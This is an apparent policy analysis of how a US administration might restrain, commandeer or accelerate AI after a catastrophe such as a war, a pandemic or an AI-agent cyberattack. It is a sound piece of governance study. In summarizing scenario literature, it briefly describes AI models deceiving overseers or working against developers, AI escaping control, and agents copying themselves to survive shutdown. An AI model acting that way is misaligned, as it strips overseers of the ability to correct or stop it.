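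In an interview reported on November 9, Trump told CBS that AI's dangers were manageable and that he did not mind guardrails. He was open to working on them with Democrats, as long as regulation did not leave the United States far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) leaves unclear how strict a safeguard he would accept. His tone had changed, but by then the companies' only new commitments were voluntary.

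### How much do these statements predict?

Trump's record suggests that his statements are a poor guide to which tools he would use. On March 22, 2020, he defended his reluctance to direct companies under the Defense Production Act by citing Venezuela's experience with nationalization. Five days later he told officials to use the Act on General Motors. By then the pandemic had worsened, governors were asking for ventilators, and he was annoyed with the company.

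His AI policy has also changed under pressure. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 treated regulation mainly as an obstacle in the race with China. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) traces the more cautious policy of June 2026 to three developments, none of them a catastrophe: evidence that models could get around their guardrails, the dispute over Anthropic's contract, and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

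Trump's stated goals have been steadier. In nearly every statement since July 2025, including the November interview, he has said he wants to stay ahead of China. He might therefore shut down a particular model within a day of an attack, but he seems much less likely to stop all American training while Chinese companies continued theirs. If the catastrophe came after January 2029, a different president would be in office, and this part of the forecast would need to be redone.

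### What exercises and scenarios add

Much of the writing about AI emergencies consists of hypothetical scenarios, which can show that a sequence of events is plausible but not how often officials would choose it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents three: an AI system escapes control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each, the paper examines how the federal government could detect the threat, what it could do, and where it would fail, but no one played the president and made decisions as the scenario unfolded.

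In the first story, an AI model speeds up a company's research tenfold. Tests show that the model may soon be able to deceive its overseers, but the company keeps using it because it fears that a less careful competitor will get ahead. Some worried employees don't know whom in the government to tell. The authors assumed that AI could rapidly accelerate its own development and that developers might be unable to control its goals, which they consider plausible but not certain.

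Emergency powers would do little in this scenario, because the president can't restrain a project that officials don't know is dangerous. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend regular interviews with AI company staff, a hotline with trained experts, inspectors inside the companies, emergency drills, and agreed warning signs that would trigger a response plan. Amodei's September promise to give independent evaluators permanent access inside Anthropic would provide some of the same oversight, although the evaluators would not be government inspectors.

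Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four long-term directions for AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless the world changes course. Governments could build the means to halt dangerous AI and then agree to use them; the United States could run a national project to get ahead of everyone; companies could continue with light regulation; or countries could slow one another down by threatening sabotage. The authors rated the risks of each direction themselves:

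| Direction | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as a lasting dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher use these ratings to argue for a halt without predicting that one will happen. They want governments to prepare for a halt before there is enough political will to order it, and they include emergency planning in their list of roughly 400 open research questions.

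*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a more detailed story. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing it, but they chose the plot themselves. China steals the weights of the leading American company's model, and later a leaked memo reveals that a newer model may be working against its developers. Officials join a committee that oversees the company. In the version where the committee decides to slow down, the president wants the company to be able to pause without losing its advantage over China. He uses the Defense Production Act to end its American competitors' projects and give it most of their computing power, which leaves it with about half of the world's supply.

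Games with live players provide better evidence about decisions, though the stakes are imaginary and the organizers decide what information the players receive. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which people play governments and AI companies. The organizers observed that unexpected crises could sharply change the course of a game, and that international agreements often emerged but players had trouble making them hold. These observations don't show how many players halted or nationalized AI.

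In the exercise described in RAND's *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), players acted as the president's senior security advisers after large cyberattacks whose source was unclear. Their choices depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI system that had escaped control. That supports asking first, in a real crisis, whom officials blame and what role a rival state plays.

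In June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks, held its first exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from government and industry practiced sharing information and coordinating a response. The exercise did not test whether officials would compel a company to stop training or hand over its model.

Public forecasts of nationalization would not help much either unless they specified the kind of catastrophe. A 5% chance that the government takes over an AI company by 2030 could mean that catastrophes are unlikely, or that they are fairly likely but rarely lead to a takeover.

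### A great-power war

In a war with China over Taiwan, the government would probably begin by claiming computing time for military work. It would use rated orders under the DPA, if Congress had kept the Act in force, and could give the most urgent projects a DX rating. Officials would also press AI companies to remove any remaining limits on military use.

Much of this would happen without compulsion. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their models on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A company with such an agreement might welcome a wartime order, because the order would also protect its access to chips. Compulsion would matter most for companies that refused and for cloud providers whose other customers would lose capacity.

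The strongest reason to expect less AI development is the industry's dependence on chips from Taiwan. A blockade of the island could stop new supplies for months or longer, and the military would have first claim on the remaining chips. Frontier training could then slow even if every official wanted more AI. A smaller conflict, like the war with Iran, may have little effect on AI either way.

### A natural pandemic

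AI would probably be a minor concern at the start of a natural pandemic. The first orders would cover protective equipment, tests and drugs, as they did in 2020. After that, the government might place a rated order for computing time to design vaccines, or use Title III to promise to buy useful AI tools. Health companies would benefit more than frontier developers.

The opposite could happen if people came to fear AI models that can work with biological data. Scientists would publish the virus's genetic sequence within weeks, and officials might worry that someone would use a model to make the virus more dangerous. People argued for years over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and in a new pandemic many would suspect, before anyone had evidence, that AI had helped create the virus. The government might then restrict biological models even if they had played no part in causing the pandemic.

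### An engineered pandemic in which people suspect AI

If investigators suspected that someone had used a particular model to design the pathogen, officials would probably first try to cut off public access to the model. They could ask the company to withdraw it. If the company refused, the Commerce Department could send another "is informed" letter, which might again lead to a shutdown for everyone. Investigators would also demand the company's records of who had asked the model what, most likely with ordinary criminal subpoenas.

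After a biological attack, officials could easily blame the wrong model, or blame AI when a trained biologist had done the work alone. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, some officials and commentators suspected Iraq. The FBI took almost seven years to conclude that an American biodefense scientist had sent them. Even if officials identified the right model, an order to its developer could not remove copies that people had already downloaded if its weights had been published.

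The main reason to expect acceleration is that doctors and vaccine designers might need the same kind of model to fight the disease. The government would then want exceptions for approved users, like those it gave American organizations for Mythos 5 in June 2026. The anthrax attacks led Congress to tighten the rules on who could possess dangerous pathogens, but they also led to a rise in federal spending on biodefense research at the National Institutes of Health, from about $50 million in 2001 to well over $1 billion by 2003. The extra funding led more laboratories to work with the organisms that the new rules were meant to control.

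### A large cyberattack by AI agents

Suppose AI agents shut down banks and power companies in several states. The government would first want whoever ran the agents to switch them off. An American developer would almost certainly try to do so before being ordered to, since it would face enormous lawsuits and possibly criminal charges. If the developer could not identify the agents or would not cooperate, the president might declare a new emergency or use the existing emergency over foreign hacking, but neither would clearly authorize shutting down a domestic model. If there were a threat of war, section 706 of the Communications Act might let the government cut the developer's network connections.

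A dedicated shutdown power would help only if Congress settled the details in advance. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) considers it dangerously unclear who would use such a power, what it would turn off and what would justify it. AI agents that had copied themselves to other computers would keep running after their developer closed its data centers. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examined shutting down the internet, setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude to destroy electronics, and fighting the rogue system with other AI, and found serious problems with all three.

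The last of these options is the best reason to expect acceleration. Defenders would need AI to find and repair software flaws faster than the attackers could exploit them. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 already calls for a clearinghouse for the government and companies to cooperate on such flaws. After an attack, the government might speed up the release of defensive models to utilities and hospitals while blocking public access to them. If the attack had damaged the grid, the government might also ask or order data centers to use less power.

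| Catastrophe | Likely first order | Legal tool | Main direction | Strongest reason to expect the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | Priority computing time for the military | Rated orders under the DPA | Commandeer and accelerate military AI | A loss of Taiwanese chips slows frontier training |
| Natural pandemic | Medical supplies first, perhaps computing time later | Rated orders and Title III purchases | Accelerate medical AI slightly | Fear that biological models could make the disease worse |
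| Engineered pandemic with AI suspected | Withdrawal of the suspected model from public use | A request, then an export-license letter | Restrain public access | Vaccine designers need similar models |
| Large cyberattack by AI agents | Shutdown or isolation of the agents | A request; an export letter or section 706 in some cases | Restrain the system responsible | Defenders need AI to repair software quickly |

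The response to a war is the easiest to predict, because the government has used priority orders in wars for decades and already has military AI contracts. The response to an engineered pandemic is the hardest to predict, because it depends almost entirely on what investigators find and how long they take.

### Could a catastrophe lead to a halt?

A lasting halt would most likely come through Congress. The Patriot Act drew on many proposals that officials had wanted for years, and if AI caused mass deaths, members would likewise already have the Kill Switch Act to draw on. Existing powers could restrict particular models while Congress worked on a law, but they could not easily support a year-long general halt.

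An emergency law might also give the president broad discretion instead of requiring a halt. That would suit Trump's view that AI mainly needs a strong president. A president could then stop some companies, exempt others, and perhaps use the power to build a national project.

Another reason not to dismiss a halt is that the companies might support one. Industries have usually resisted emergency restrictions, but in September 2026 several leading AI executives asked for slower development before any catastrophe had happened. After a catastrophe, some of them might stop training voluntarily and ask the government to make their competitors stop too. Altman particularly wanted the government's help with international coordination, because an American halt would be much easier to sustain if China joined it.

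### All three at once

Something like this mixture happened in June 2026, without a catastrophe. On June 2 Trump created the voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. Four days later he signed a national security memorandum to speed up military use of AI. It gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. It also let the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly acted against its policy, which pressured companies that wanted to limit military use. By the end of the following week, the Commerce Department had restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

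A government could restrain, commandeer and accelerate AI at the same time without seeing a conflict. Officials who think a model is powerful enough to be dangerous in public hands have a reason to want it for the military, and a catastrophe would make both concerns more urgent. Within a week, the government might take the most capable models off the market, claim computing time for its own work, and offer money and permits to companies that joined a defense program. The DPA order in *AI 2027* does nearly all of this at once, closing some companies' projects and strengthening another's.

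The combination would protect against some dangers better than others. Limits on public release make it harder for criminals to misuse a model. They do much less to stop a model from escaping control, because that can happen inside a company or a military laboratory. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse under an American national project as low, but the risk of losing control as high. Secrecy could make that risk worse if it kept outside researchers from testing the models and made employees afraid to report problems.
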